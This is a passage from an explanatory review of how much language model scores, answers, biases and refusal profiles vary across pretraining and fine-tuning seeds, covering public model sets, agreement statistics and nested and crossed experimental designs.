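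A researcher usually won't find a second run of the same recipe to compare with the first. Heineman and colleagues, for example, used the existing last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2 at all four sizes to measure how much one model's score moves late in training, but they trained new models to measure how much scores differ between seeds.

In October 2026, Chang and colleagues released 150 assistants made from DataDecide's 75 base models with a billion weights. They put each base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They also released some smaller assistants, made from DataDecide models with 150 and 300 million weights, and labels for whether each model refused each prompt. They stopped before OLMo 2's reinforcement learning stages, which add no safety data, so these models can't be used to study how a disposition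 changes during reinforcement learning.

The 150 assistants are the closest match to the researcher's question about sycophancy, since they respond to a user and come from independent pretraining runs. Testing them all would take a lot of work, because twenty answers to each of her thousand questions would mean three million answers before she objects to any of them. Chang and colleagues collected nearly 19 million responses from these models. She could start with the twelve assistants that share one data recipe, made from three pretraining runs with four post-training seeds each, and add the others if the result looks promising.

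Shared fine-tuned models are a poor substitute for a planned set, even when several have similar descriptions. Choi and colleagues read nearly 300 model cards. In two, the developer reports picking the best of three seeds, and in another, the developer mentions discarding a failed run with a different learning rate. Most cards give no information about other runs, so a collection of shared models could consist mostly of runs selected for their results without anyone knowing.

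### Matching a question to a set

| Question | Where to start | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Does a trait vary by seed? | PolyPythias, or the MultiBERTs for a classification task | PolyPythias models are small, and BERT needs fine-tuning first |
| Do starting weights or data order matter more? | the twenty runs of Heineman and colleagues | one model size |
| When does a trait appear in pretraining? | PolyPythias, or Stanford's GPT-2 runs for finer spacing | no models above 410 million weights |
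| Does the data recipe matter more than the run? | DataDecide at a billion weights | three runs per data recipe, and many similar data recipes |
| Does a trait survive post-training? | the 150 assistants of Chang and colleagues | no reinforcement learning |
| Which post-training stage changes a trait? | OLMo 2 or Olmo 3 | usually one run per recipe |

A study may need two of these sets. Someone who finds a trait in Olmo 3 could use its checkpoints to see when the trait appeared, then look for a similar trait in PolyPythias or among the 150 assistants to see how much it varies across seeds. Those models were trained with different recipes from Olmo 3's, so the researcher can use that variation to judge how cautious to be about the Olmo 3 result, but not as an error bar for it.

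### What the sets leave out

No public set includes repeated runs of models with more than a billion weights. For larger models, researchers have only the figures that Madaan and colleagues published from their ten runs, which cover 13 standard tests and no dispositions. Those models aren't public, so nobody outside the team can run new tests on them. PolyPythias covers a thirtyfold range of sizes, so it can show whether the spread in a trait grows or shrinks as models get bigger. Applying that trend to the largest Olmo 3 model would still mean extrapolating to almost 80 times the size of the largest PolyPythias model.

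The small number of runs per recipe makes it hard to measure the spread precisely. Suppose the scores of three runs have a standard deviation of 2 points. If scores across runs follow a bell curve, a 95 percent interval for the true standard deviation extends from about 1 point to more than 12. With the same standard deviation, the interval would be about 1.4 to 3.7 points for ten runs and about 1.6 to 2.8 for 25. On most of their tests, the highest spread that Magnusson and colleagues report for any data recipe is roughly 2 points. Because that is the highest of 25 estimates from three runs each, it is likely to be partly due to chance.

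DataDecide offers a partial way around this. If the spread is about the same for all 25 data recipes, a researcher can combine their estimates and measure it about as precisely as with 51 runs of one recipe. But the spread could differ if some recipes largely determine a trait and others leave it to chance. The combined estimate would then be too high for some recipes and too low for others, and three runs of each would be too few to tell which.

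The sets also cover a narrow range of training. The public ones were trained largely on English text, and none repeats the reinforcement learning that shapes current reasoning models. The cheapest extension would be to post-train existing base models, as Chang and colleagues did. Applying the same procedure to the twenty runs of Heineman and colleagues would give researchers many more independently pretrained assistants from closely matched recipes than the three per data recipe now available.

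## Measuring how far scores and single answers differ

A researcher can ask repeated runs the same questions and compare the results in increasing detail: first each run's average score, then whether two runs give the same answer to each question, and then whether they assign the same probability to every possible answer. Two models with identical probabilities must choose the same answers, and two models with the same answers must have the same score. The reverse isn't true, because models with the same score can give different answers, and models can choose the same answers while assigning different probabilities.

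### Average scores

The largest models in these comparisons come from ten Meta training runs and have 7 billion weights each. Madaan and colleagues gave them 13 standard tests and calculated how much the scores varied between runs, averaged over 21 checkpoints. They also calculated the usual error bar for a single model, which reflects only the choice of questions. The table gives some of their results in percentage points, with their 95 percent margins converted to standard errors.

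| Test | Questions | Mean score | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
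| MMLU, standard | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, fill-in version | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

The spread between runs is small on large tests. Two runs would typically differ by about a quarter of a point on HellaSwag and by more than two points on COPA, which has only 100 questions. On most tests the spread is also smaller than the standard error, because all ten runs answer the same questions and an unusually hard set lowers every score alike. A developer comparing two pretraining collections on one test can therefore detect smaller differences by using the spread between runs than by using the standard error. After fine-tuning, the spread can be larger than the standard error, as it was in the Greek reasoning experiments of Kirouane and Petrocheilos.

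The last two columns also show which spreads are too wide to be due to chance. If ten equally good models made independent errors on different questions, the standard deviation of their scores could not exceed the standard error. On BIG-Bench Hard and the standard version of MMLU, the standard deviation is more than 1.5 times the standard error, so a run's errors on different questions must be related.

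One possible reason for the spread on MMLU is that the models were still scoring near chance. A model that can't answer may favor one letter, and its score then depends on how often that letter is correct. The fill-in version, which scores the text of each answer instead of its letter, produced higher scores and less than half the spread. Fully trained large models do better with letters, but Madaan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the two formats across 70 models. They recommend the fill-in version for comparing models early in training.

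They also recommend recording the probability that a model gives to the right answer instead of marking each answer right or wrong. They judge the two methods by dividing the mean score by the standard deviation between runs. On PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, this ratio is 1,641 for probabilities and 199 for accuracy. But the mean includes the score a model would get by guessing. The average probability on PIQA was 0.517, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Using only the score above the guessing level, the ratio is about 53 for probabilities and 70 for accuracy. On COPA, probabilities still have the higher ratio after this adjustment, about 46 compared with 14 for accuracy, so it makes sense to calculate both measures.

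Someone with a single pretraining run can find out which tests are noisy. Heineman and colleagues found that tests whose scores vary a lot among the last checkpoints of one run also tend to vary a lot between runs. Variation among the last checkpoints accounted for 82 percent of the differences between tests in how much scores varied with the starting weights, and 86 percent of the differences in how much they varied with the data order. These were tests of ability, and the result may not carry over to dispositions.

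### Two runs that went wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues also found stable accuracy across seeds in the PolyPythias set of smaller models, which has ten seeds at each size. They took four tests on which every model beat chance and looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. Of the 50 combinations of size and seed, only seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights stood out. The two-standard-deviation cutoff is rough, and a formal test would need more tasks, but those two runs were also the only ones whose training error jumped suddenly.

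The weights of these two runs looked abnormal long before their scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues calculated statistics for each checkpoint, such as the average size and spread of the weights. They then traced each run's path with a hidden Markov model, which divides a sequence of measurements into a few states. The eight normal runs at that size passed through the states in one order. The two faulty runs entered the third state early, never moved normally to the fourth, and later fell back to earlier states.

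This warning sign is of limited use because it comes late in training. The number of checkpoints a run spent in each state predicted the final accuracy of the ten largest models almost perfectly, but only with data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the run is 84 percent complete. The good fit also depends heavily on the two failed runs, since it is easy to separate eight similar runs from two bad ones.

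Two failures in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate from about 0.5 to 14 percent. Both occurred at the largest size, so the rate may depend on the recipe.

### The original BERT and its reproductions

Most released models have no repeat training runs to compare them with, but the MultiBERTs provide 25 for the original BERT. If the original were a 26th run of the same recipe, it would have a 2 in 26 chance of scoring above or below all the others on any given test. It does so on three of ten tests, scoring above them on the duplicate-question test and below them on both versions of SQuAD, a reading test. That is more than chance would usually produce, but it doesn't prove the recipe was different, because scores on related tests tend to move together.

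Training length explains part of the difference. The original BERT's published recipe has one million training steps, while the MultiBERTs had two million. Sellam and colleagues found that models stopped at one million steps matched the original on SQuAD but did worse on GLUE, a collection of language tests. With two million steps, the models matched it on GLUE but beat it on the newer version of SQuAD by 1.9 to 2.9 points.

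The SQuAD comparison includes only one original BERT, the copy Google released. An average MultiBERTs run scores higher than that copy, but this can't show that the new training recipe is better than the old one, because nobody can rerun the old one with the original data.

### Agreement answer by answer

Suppose two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions. Each says "true" 50 times, and each gets 70 right.

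| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 50 | 20 |
| Model A wrong | 20 | 10 |

The models have identical scores but answer 40 questions differently. They agree on the other 60, since two wrong answers to a true-or-false question must be the same. Some of that agreement is luck, because two models that each say "true" half the time would match on 50 questions by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

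κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which the models agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one picks each option. In the example, κ is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.2. A kappa of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree as often as they would by chance.

Van der Wal and colleagues calculated kappa between each PolyPythias model and the model of the same size trained with seed 0. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. If two models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give different answers to about three questions in eight. So runs with stable accuracy still disagreed on a large share of the questions.

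The early peak came when models were only beginning to give non-random answers. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the models all started with the same wrong default, so the peak probably doesn't show that they had learned the same things. They also found that each model's answers kept moving closer to its own final answers after step 10,000, while agreement between runs stayed flat, so each run was settling on its own set of answers.

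A researcher repeating this analysis might prefer to compare every pair of runs (45 pairs for ten runs), because anything unusual about a single reference model affects every result. In PolyPythias, seed 0 appears to be the original Pythia model, which probably trained on a different version of the data at the two smallest sizes.

The gap between scores and answers also appears after fine-tuning. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT models of five sizes with ten seeds each and fine-tuned each model five times. They tested the models on judging whether one sentence implies another, the task on which McCoy and colleagues had found large differences in the use of shortcuts. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.2 or 0.3 points at every size, but two models with different pretraining seeds gave different answers to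 10 or 11 percent of the questions. On a task with three labels, that disagreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.85. This is much higher than in PolyPythias, which is unsurprising because these models were fine-tuned on the task itself.

Disagreement of this size can mislead anyone who compares two recipes question by question. In one comparison by Zhong and colleagues, the largest BERT model did worse than the next largest on 4.5 percent of questions, which could suggest that size hurt it there. But two models of the next-largest size that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on 8 percent. To separate real declines from luck, the team calculated the share of the 50 models of each size that got each question right. They then formed two groups with the same mixture of sizes and counted the apparent declines between them, which could only be luck. After subtracting these, the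 largest recipe was still worse than the smallest on at least 4 percent of questions, although it scored 10 points higher overall. With enough runs, question-by-question results can therefore describe a recipe.

Models agree less often when the questions differ from the training data. Sellam and colleagues report that MultiBERTs models with different pretraining seeds agreed on 90 percent of ordinary sentence pairs but only 82 percent of the trap sentences McCoy and colleagues used. Accuracy on the trap sentences varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

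A model's accuracy can vary less across seeds than another's even when its individual answers vary more. Bui, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with about 350 million weights, and Llama 3.2, with about 3 billion, using ten seeds each on twelve tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was 7.4 points for RoBERTa and 1.6 for Llama, yet pairs of runs agreed on 87 percent of answers for RoBERTa and only 81 percent for Llama. Llama's agreement was higher on some other tasks. Model size can't be the only reason Llama's scores were steadier, because Bui and colleagues adjusted only about 2 million of its weights during fine-tuning but all of RoBERTa's.

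### Comparing whole distributions

Two models can choose the same answer with different confidence. If one gives "true" a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.6, both answer "true", and this counts as full agreement under kappa. But a user who samples answers would see "false" twice as often from the second model.

*Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are:

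KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) × log(p(s) / q(s))

The sum covers every possible next token s, where p(s) is one model's probability for s and q(s) is the other's. It is zero only when the two models give every token the same probability. In the example, with natural logarithms, it is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, averaged this quantity over pairs of PolyPythias runs and over 4,662 tokens of text to get the expected per-token KL divergence between seeds. They chose KL divergence because correlations between models' predictions can mislead. Two untrained models give every token nearly the same probability, so their predictions are almost identical, but they are uncorrelated because the tiny deviations from uniform are random. If two models both predict words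 by their overall frequency, their predictions can correlate almost perfectly even if one model is much more confident than the other.

The divergence went through four phases during training:

| Steps | Distance between runs | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | barely changes | giving all tokens about equal probability |
| 16 to 256 | falls sharply | learning how common each token is, mostly ignoring context |
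| 256 to 2,000 | rises sharply | starting to use context, differently in each run |
| 2,000 to the end | falls slowly | improving their use of context |

Prediction error fell throughout, so in the third phase the models all got better at predicting text while becoming less alike. The last phase began around the time the models became better at using earlier parts of a text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that the internal mechanisms behind this ability, known as induction heads, may also stabilize training. The timing fits this explanation, but they didn't test it by changing the induction heads.

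The distance between runs fell faster in larger models, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started. The largest models came together fastest even though their sample included seed 3, one of the two faulty runs at that size. Seed 3 appears in four of the ten pairs and probably made the largest models look less alike than normal runs would.

Different runs ended with similar probabilities for common tokens and for grammatical words such as "the". For rare tokens they ended further apart than before training, and nouns, verbs and adjectives also varied more than grammatical words. This may be why kappa stayed flat in PolyPythias while the larger models' distributions moved closer together. Grammatical words make up much of ordinary text, but the right answer to a science question usually depends on a noun.

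Fehlauer and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern when the models chose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The last two phases also appeared in the MultiBERTs, whose checkpoints start too late to show the first two. All this evidence comes from English text, and training steps were growing larger during the early phases, which may have affected the timing.

### A real difference or a noisy test

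The gender bias results in PolyPythias show how hard a wide spread can be to interpret. Van der Wal and colleagues tested the models on grammar, such as choosing "herself" over "himself" after a woman's name, and on two measures of bias. The models learned the grammar between steps 100 and 1,000. At about the same time, they shifted suddenly toward male words such as "man" in simple sentence templates. Their preference for stereotyped sentences over less stereotyped ones also rose, though less sharply. But the bias scores varied a lot between seeds.

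Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that this spread comes from unreliable tests, which may have too few items or badly written ones, and not from real differences in bias. That's plausible, but they don't test it. A wide spread can also reflect real differences, as in the MultiBERTs pronoun systems, where much of the variation in bias came from pretraining.

The split-half check that Jordan used for image classifiers could show whether the bias test is precise enough. If the runs that look most biased on one random half of the test don't also look most biased on the other half, the test is too noisy to separate the runs, and a researcher needs more questions before she trains more models. With only ten runs, a correlation below about 0.63 between the halves could easily be chance, so it would be better to repeat the check at all five model sizes.

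A strong correlation would show that the runs differ in something, but it might not be bias. If the stereotyped sentences were shorter, a run that prefers shorter sentences would score consistently on both halves. A researcher would then need a second test of the same trait, written differently, to see whether the runs rank in the same order.

Whether a spread in scores reflects real differences in quality also affects whether a developer should train many copies and pick the best. Doing so would have gained almost nothing with the image classifiers Jordan tested, but it was worthwhile with his fine-tuned copies of the larger BERT, which did differ in quality.

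### Does the spread shrink in larger models?

The evidence is clearest for probabilities and internal workings, which are more alike across runs in larger models. Besides the KL results, *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports how similarly the PolyPythias runs distribute attention, the way a model weighs parts of a text when predicting the next token. Each run's agreement with the average of the other nine rose from 0.78 at 14 million weights to 0.95 at 160 million. It was 0.94 at 410 million, perhaps because that group contains the two faulty runs.

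Larger models do not show the same trend toward agreement on single answers. In the models of Zhong and colleagues, disagreement between pretraining seeds fell only from 10.7 percent in the smallest model to 10.1 percent in the largest, while disagreement between fine-tuning seeds rose from 7.2 to 8.6 percent. The spread in accuracy also hardly changed. Larger models may become more alike in how they predict ordinary text without agreeing more on difficult questions, but the two results come from different model families and tasks.

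These trends are weak evidence about the large models people use today. The PolyPythias models and the largest BERT all have fewer than half a billion weights. Madaan and colleagues compare runs of models with 7 billion weights, but the figures they report for this comparison are average scores, so we can't tell from them whether runs of that size agree on individual answers.

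## Separating pretraining, post-training and chance

Chance affects both the pretraining and the post-training of an assistant. If two assistants trained with the same recipe refuse requests at different rates, the difference could come from either stage, or from the small number of answers sampled from each model. Researchers can't tell which by comparing the two finished models. They need a group of models in which some share a base model and others don't, and the design of that group determines which questions they can answer.

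### Nested runs

In a *nested design*, a researcher pretrains several base models from each recipe and then post-trains each base model several times. Differences between two assistants from the same base model (siblings) come only from post-training, while differences between two assistants from different base models of the same recipe (cousins) come from both pretraining and post-training.

Suppose a researcher pretrains three base models from one recipe, post-trains each twice, and measures the percentage of harmful requests that each of the six resulting assistants refuses.

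| Base model | First post-training run | Second post-training run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| B | 41 | 43 | 42 |
| C | 35 | 39 | 37 |

The variance within the three pairs is 8, 2 and 8. The average of these, 6, is her estimate of the variance from post-training. The averages of the three base models have a variance of 25, but pretraining doesn't account for all of it. Each average covers only two assistants, so it still contains some post-training luck. An average of two has half the variance of a single assistant, which is 3 here, so she subtracts 3 from 25 and puts the variance from pretraining at 22. In general:

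pretraining variance ≈ variance of the base models' averages − (post-training variance / P)

P is the number of post-training runs per base model. In the example, pretraining accounts for 22 of 28, or about 79 percent, of the variance between assistants. With several recipes, she can repeat the subtraction for recipes, removing the chance variation between base models from the differences between recipes. Three base models give only a rough estimate, and if post-training varies a lot, the subtraction can produce a negative number.

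Sellam and colleagues trained their pronoun system 25 times on each of five MultiBERTs pretraining runs. The gender bias score was 0.368 for the systems built on one pretraining run and 0.571 for those built on another. With 25 systems per pretraining run, chance variation from the later training mostly averages out, so the gap reflects a difference between the two pretraining runs.

Nesting also affects how much evidence a set of models provides. Zhong and colleagues compared 50 models of each BERT size, with five fine-tuned from each base model. When they treated all 50 as independent, they estimated that their largest BERT did worse than the smallest on at least 6 percent of questions. Models fine-tuned from the same base model aren't independent, so they combined each group of five into one, which lowered the minimum to 4 percent.

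### Swapping the instruction data

A nested design with one post-training recipe can't show how much the instruction data matter, because every assistant learns from the same examples. Researchers can measure this with a *crossed design*, in which they train every base model on every instruction dataset. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used one to find out where cognitive biases in language models come from in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*.

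A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judgment, such as preferring a treatment when it is described by its 90 percent survival rate rather than its 10 percent mortality rate. Itzhak and colleagues tested for 32 of these biases by comparing a model's answers to two versions of a question, one neutral and one with an element that could sway the answer. To test for anchoring, for example, the neutral version asks how much to allocate to some purpose, and the other version first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The bias score is the difference between the answers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and it is positive when the model shifts in the direction the bias predicts.

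They chose two base models, OLMo-7B from Ai2 and T5-11B from Google, because the released assistants made from them had opposite biases on some tests. On the certainty effect, a tendency to overvalue sure outcomes, the OLMo assistant scored −0.13 and the T5 assistant 0.17. But the OLMo assistant had been trained on instruction data from Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and the T5 assistant on data from Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. With only these two assistants, nobody could tell whether the base model or the instruction data caused the difference.

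Itzhak and colleagues therefore trained each base model on both datasets, with three seeds for each of the four combinations, producing twelve assistants. To reduce computation, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The seed determined the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights.

They first checked how much the seed alone changed the biases. Bias scores varied slightly more across seeds than MMLU subject scores did, and some biases were near zero with one seed and much stronger with another. The average over three seeds was more reliable, but its correlation with the released assistants' scores was only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. The lower-compute training method and the smaller Flan dataset may account for some of the mismatch.

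To compare the four combinations, they treated each assistant's 32 bias scores as a point in space and asked which grouping put similar assistants together. One measure of this is the *silhouette score*. For each assistant, a is its average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / the larger of a and b

The average over all assistants is close to 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, and close to 0 if they overlap.

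| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| by base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| by instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| at random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The base model mattered more than the instruction data. Assistants with different base models were about 12 percent farther apart than assistants with the same one, while different instruction data added only about 4 percent. Grouping assistants by base model was significantly better than grouping them at random, but grouping them by instruction data was not. The team had chosen these models because they had some opposing biases, and on those biases most assistants still leaned the same way as their base model after the instruction data was swapped.

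The effect is still small, since a silhouette score of 0.104 means the groups overlap heavily. Part of the overlap probably comes from seed noise, which spreads out assistants of the same kind. The instruction data also had a detectable effect when Itzhak and colleagues used a separate score for each of 6,000 test scenarios. The silhouette scores were then 0.066 for the base model and 0.034 for the instruction data, both significantly better than chance. The evidence that the base model matters more than these two datasets is better than the evidence for the stronger claim that biases originate in pretraining.

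The study also can't show which part of pretraining matters. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text, and each is a single run, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models, including chance. If Ai2 pretrained OLMo-7B again with a new seed, the second model might have a different pattern of biases, and the twelve assistants can't be used to test this. Itzhak and colleagues found the same grouping by base model among publicly shared assistants built on Llama 2 and Mistral, two more base models with 7 billion weights, but each of these also came from a single pretraining run.

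### 150 assistants from 75 base models

To separate the effect of the pretraining run from that of the data, a researcher needs several runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues made 150 assistants from DataDecide models, using three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes and two post-training runs for each base model. They included safety examples in supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers drew 20 answers from each assistant to each of 3,212 prompts that a safe model should refuse, and a classifier called WildGuard labeled each answer as a refusal or not. An assistant's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its answers that weren't refusals, and its item-level profile is the list of these rates across all the prompts. The researchers then calculated the correlation between the profiles of each pair of assistants.

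Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of each rate. If a model refuses a prompt exactly half the time, the measured rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Even if the researchers tested the same model twice, the two profiles would not correlate perfectly, so a raw correlation makes all models look less alike than they are. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with a formula that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

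corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρₐ × ρ_b)

Here ρₐ and ρ_b are the *reliabilities* of the two profiles, meaning how well each would correlate with a second measurement of the same model. To estimate a profile's reliability, the team split the model's 20 answers into two sets of ten, calculated a profile from each and correlated the two. A profile based on 20 answers is more reliable than one based on ten, so they adjusted this half-sample correlation h upward, using ρ = 2h / (1 + h).

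Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two halves correlate at 0.90 for model A and 0.86 for model B. The reliabilities are then 1.80/1.90, or 0.947, and 1.72/1.86, or 0.925, and the square root of their product is 0.936. Dividing by 0.936 raises an observed correlation of 0.76 between the models to 0.81, and one of 0.92 to 0.98. Without the correction, a reader might conclude from the 0.92 that the models differ noticeably, when most of the apparent difference is sampling noise.

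The corrected correlations, averaged over the data recipes, are as follows.

| What two assistants share | Correlation of their profiles | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| the base model | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| only the data recipe | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| neither | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

Two assistants from the same base model have almost the same profile. A new pretraining run on the same data lowers the correlation between profiles by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. The drop from a new pretraining run was slightly larger in smaller models. It was 0.204 for models with 150 million weights and 0.211 for those with 300 million, compared with 0.171 for billion-weight models with the same data recipe.

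These correlations give rough shares of variance if we assume that each profile is the sum of one part common to all assistants and separate parts from the data recipe, the pretraining run and the post-training run. The correlation between two assistants is then the share of variance they have in common. About 78 percent of the variance would be common to all 150 assistants, 3 percent would come from the data recipe, 17 percent from the pretraining run and less than 2 percent from the post-training run. The pretraining run would therefore account for nearly four-fifths of the differences between assistants.

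The difference is large enough to matter for single prompts. Chang and colleagues took the prompts that one assistant failed to refuse at least 90 percent of the time. A second assistant from the same base model also reached that threshold on 75.0 percent of them, compared with 60.9 percent for an assistant from another run of the same recipe. Using the assistants' profiles, the team matched each one to the other assistant from its base model in all 75 cases, but they identified the data recipe of an unfamiliar base model in only 24 of 50 attempts.

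### The average rate behaves differently

The average non-refusal rate depends much more on the data than the profile does. Chang and colleagues attributed 49 percent of the rate's variance across the 150 assistants to the data recipe (95 percent interval 12 to 70 percent), 32 percent to the base model within a recipe (16 to 59 percent) and 19 percent to the post-training seed (11 to 37 percent), though these estimates are imprecise.

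These results are consistent with the profile correlations, because a correlation doesn't depend on a model's overall level. Suppose one assistant fails to refuse four prompts 10, 30, 50 and 70 percent of the time, and another fails on the same prompts 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time. Their profiles correlate perfectly, but their averages differ by 10 percentage points. Some data recipes apparently make models more or less likely to refuse in general without much changing which prompts they fail on most. The order of the post-training examples seems to have a similar effect, since it hardly changes the profile but accounts for about a fifth of the variance in the average.

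A researcher comparing two data recipes would usually train one model on each and compare their averages. Chang and colleagues measured how often this ranks the recipes in the wrong order, using the average over all six assistants from each recipe as the reference. Comparing one assistant per recipe gave the wrong order in 23.4 percent of comparisons. The error rate might be higher if the reference came from entirely new models, because the six assistants include the one being compared.

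The error rate is high because the recipes' averages are close together relative to the error in estimating them. The averages have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and an estimate of a recipe's average from a single assistant has a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three base models, each post-trained once, reduces the standard error to 1.99 points.

More post-training runs of one base model help much less. The base model contributes 32 parts of the variance within a recipe and the post-training seed contributes 19, so even an unlimited number of post-training runs would remove only the 19. By this estimate, the standard error would fall from 3.44 points to no lower than about 2.7. This limit is inconvenient because each of these post-training runs took only about 30 GPU-hours, while pretraining a base model again took about 745.

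### Training again from the same seed

Each pretraining run in the 150-assistant set has a different seed, so these runs can't show whether the seed determines the profile. Chang and colleagues tested this by pretraining one of the base models twice more with its original seed, the same starting weights and the same text in the same order. Only the hardware, the software versions and the order of GPU arithmetic could differ.

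Assistants made from different base models among these three same-seed runs correlated at 0.844. The correlation was 0.814 for assistants from the same data recipe but different seeds, and 0.985 for assistants that shared a base model. Repeating the seed therefore produced less than a fifth of the gain in correlation that came from sharing a base model. The 0.030 advantage over a new seed is probably real for these models, but it comes from reruns of one base model and could differ for another.

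In a separate test, Chang and colleagues started three runs from one seed on their own machines and compared the weights after every step. After the first step, at least 93 of the 99 blocks of weights differed, by a few parts per million overall. After one full rerun, the distance from the original model was 94 percent of the distance between two runs with different seeds.

Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order didn't raise the correlation either. It was 0.822 in both cases, compared with 0.823 for models that shared neither. These results mean that someone who wants to preserve a particular disposition can't rely on recording the seed instead of keeping the weights.

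### How far the refusal results extend

The largest assistants in the study have a billion weights, far fewer than those that companies deploy, and all the assistants went through nearly the same post-training. Chang and colleagues varied it for the three base models of one data recipe by replacing the safety examples with others from different public datasets. The advantage of sharing a base model was 0.178 with the new examples and 0.175 with the original ones, so the result doesn't depend on one safety dataset. Measuring how much the choice of safety data changes a profile would require comparing assistants across the two datasets, as in a crossed design.

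Many of DataDecide's collections are very similar, so the recipe might account for more of the difference between profiles in a more varied set. These models didn't go through reinforcement learning, which could make refusal either more or less uniform across base models.

Classifier errors are another problem. WildGuard missed many refusals. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8 percent, which the team lowered to 27.8 percent after checking a sample of them. Spearman's correction doesn't help here, because a mistake the classifier makes on every similar answer looks like a stable feature of the model. Two assistants from one base model write very similar answers, so shared mistakes could make them look more alike than they are.

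To check WildGuard's labels, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four assistants without knowing which model had written them. Sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.156 under their labels and by 0.203 under WildGuard's labels for the same answers. The human labels confirm the effect in these four assistants, but their interval is wide (0.036 to 0.294), and the true effect could be smaller than WildGuard's labels suggest.

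### Why BERT gave the opposite answer

Zhong and colleagues reported nearly the reverse five years earlier. For each question, they calculated how much the result varied between pretraining seeds and how much it varied between fine-tuning seeds. When the task was to judge whether one sentence implies another, their smallest BERT had a pretraining variance of 0.017 and a fine-tuning variance of 0.036. Their largest had variances of 0.007 and 0.043. Across their tasks, fine-tuning seeds contributed two to eight times as much variance as pretraining seeds.

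In the same study, models disagreed more often when their pretraining seeds differed, but those models also had different fine-tuning seeds. At the largest size, the new pretraining run added only about 1.5 percentage points of disagreement. Sellam and colleagues found a similar effect in the MultiBERTs, where changing the pretraining seed as well as the fine-tuning seed lowered agreement by 1 to 2 percentage points on average.

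In the profiles of the 150 assistants, by contrast, the pretraining run contributed roughly ten times as much variance as the post-training run. The results conflict partly because studies use "fine-tuning seed" to mean different things.

| Study | Models | What the fine-tuning seed changes | What the study measures | Which source is larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | BERT, five sizes | order of examples and starting weights of a new classifier | right or wrong on each question | fine-tuning seed, by 2 to 8 times |
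| Itzhak and colleagues | OLMo-7B and T5-11B | order of examples and starting values of added weights | 32 bias scores | base model, compared with instruction data |
| Chang and colleagues | assistants with a billion weights | order of examples only | non-refusal rate on each prompt | pretraining run, by roughly 10 times |

A fine-tuning seed changes more in BERT than in the assistants because BERT needs a new layer, and the seed also sets that layer's starting weights. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites an experiment by Dodge and colleagues in which the order of the examples and the starting weights contributed equally to the variance in fine-tuned BERT's performance. If the same held for the models of Zhong and colleagues, fixing the starting weights would halve their fine-tuning variance. Fine-tuning would then contribute about as much variance as pretraining for the smallest BERT,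 but still three times as much for the largest, so the new layer can explain only part of the conflict.

The scoring method is a less likely explanation, because fine-tuning seeds still contributed more when Zhong and colleagues repeated their analysis using the probability each model gave to the right label. Their original analysis marked each answer as right or wrong, so a tiny change in a model's confidence can flip a mark when two labels are almost equally probable. A non-refusal rate based on 20 answers changes more gradually.

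BERT's fine-tuning was also known to be unstable. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) traced much of the variation between seeds to vanishing gradients, which make the weight updates so small that the model almost stops learning. A simple change to the procedure made the results much more consistent. But Zhong and colleagues' models probably didn't fail outright in this way, because their accuracy hardly varied between seeds.

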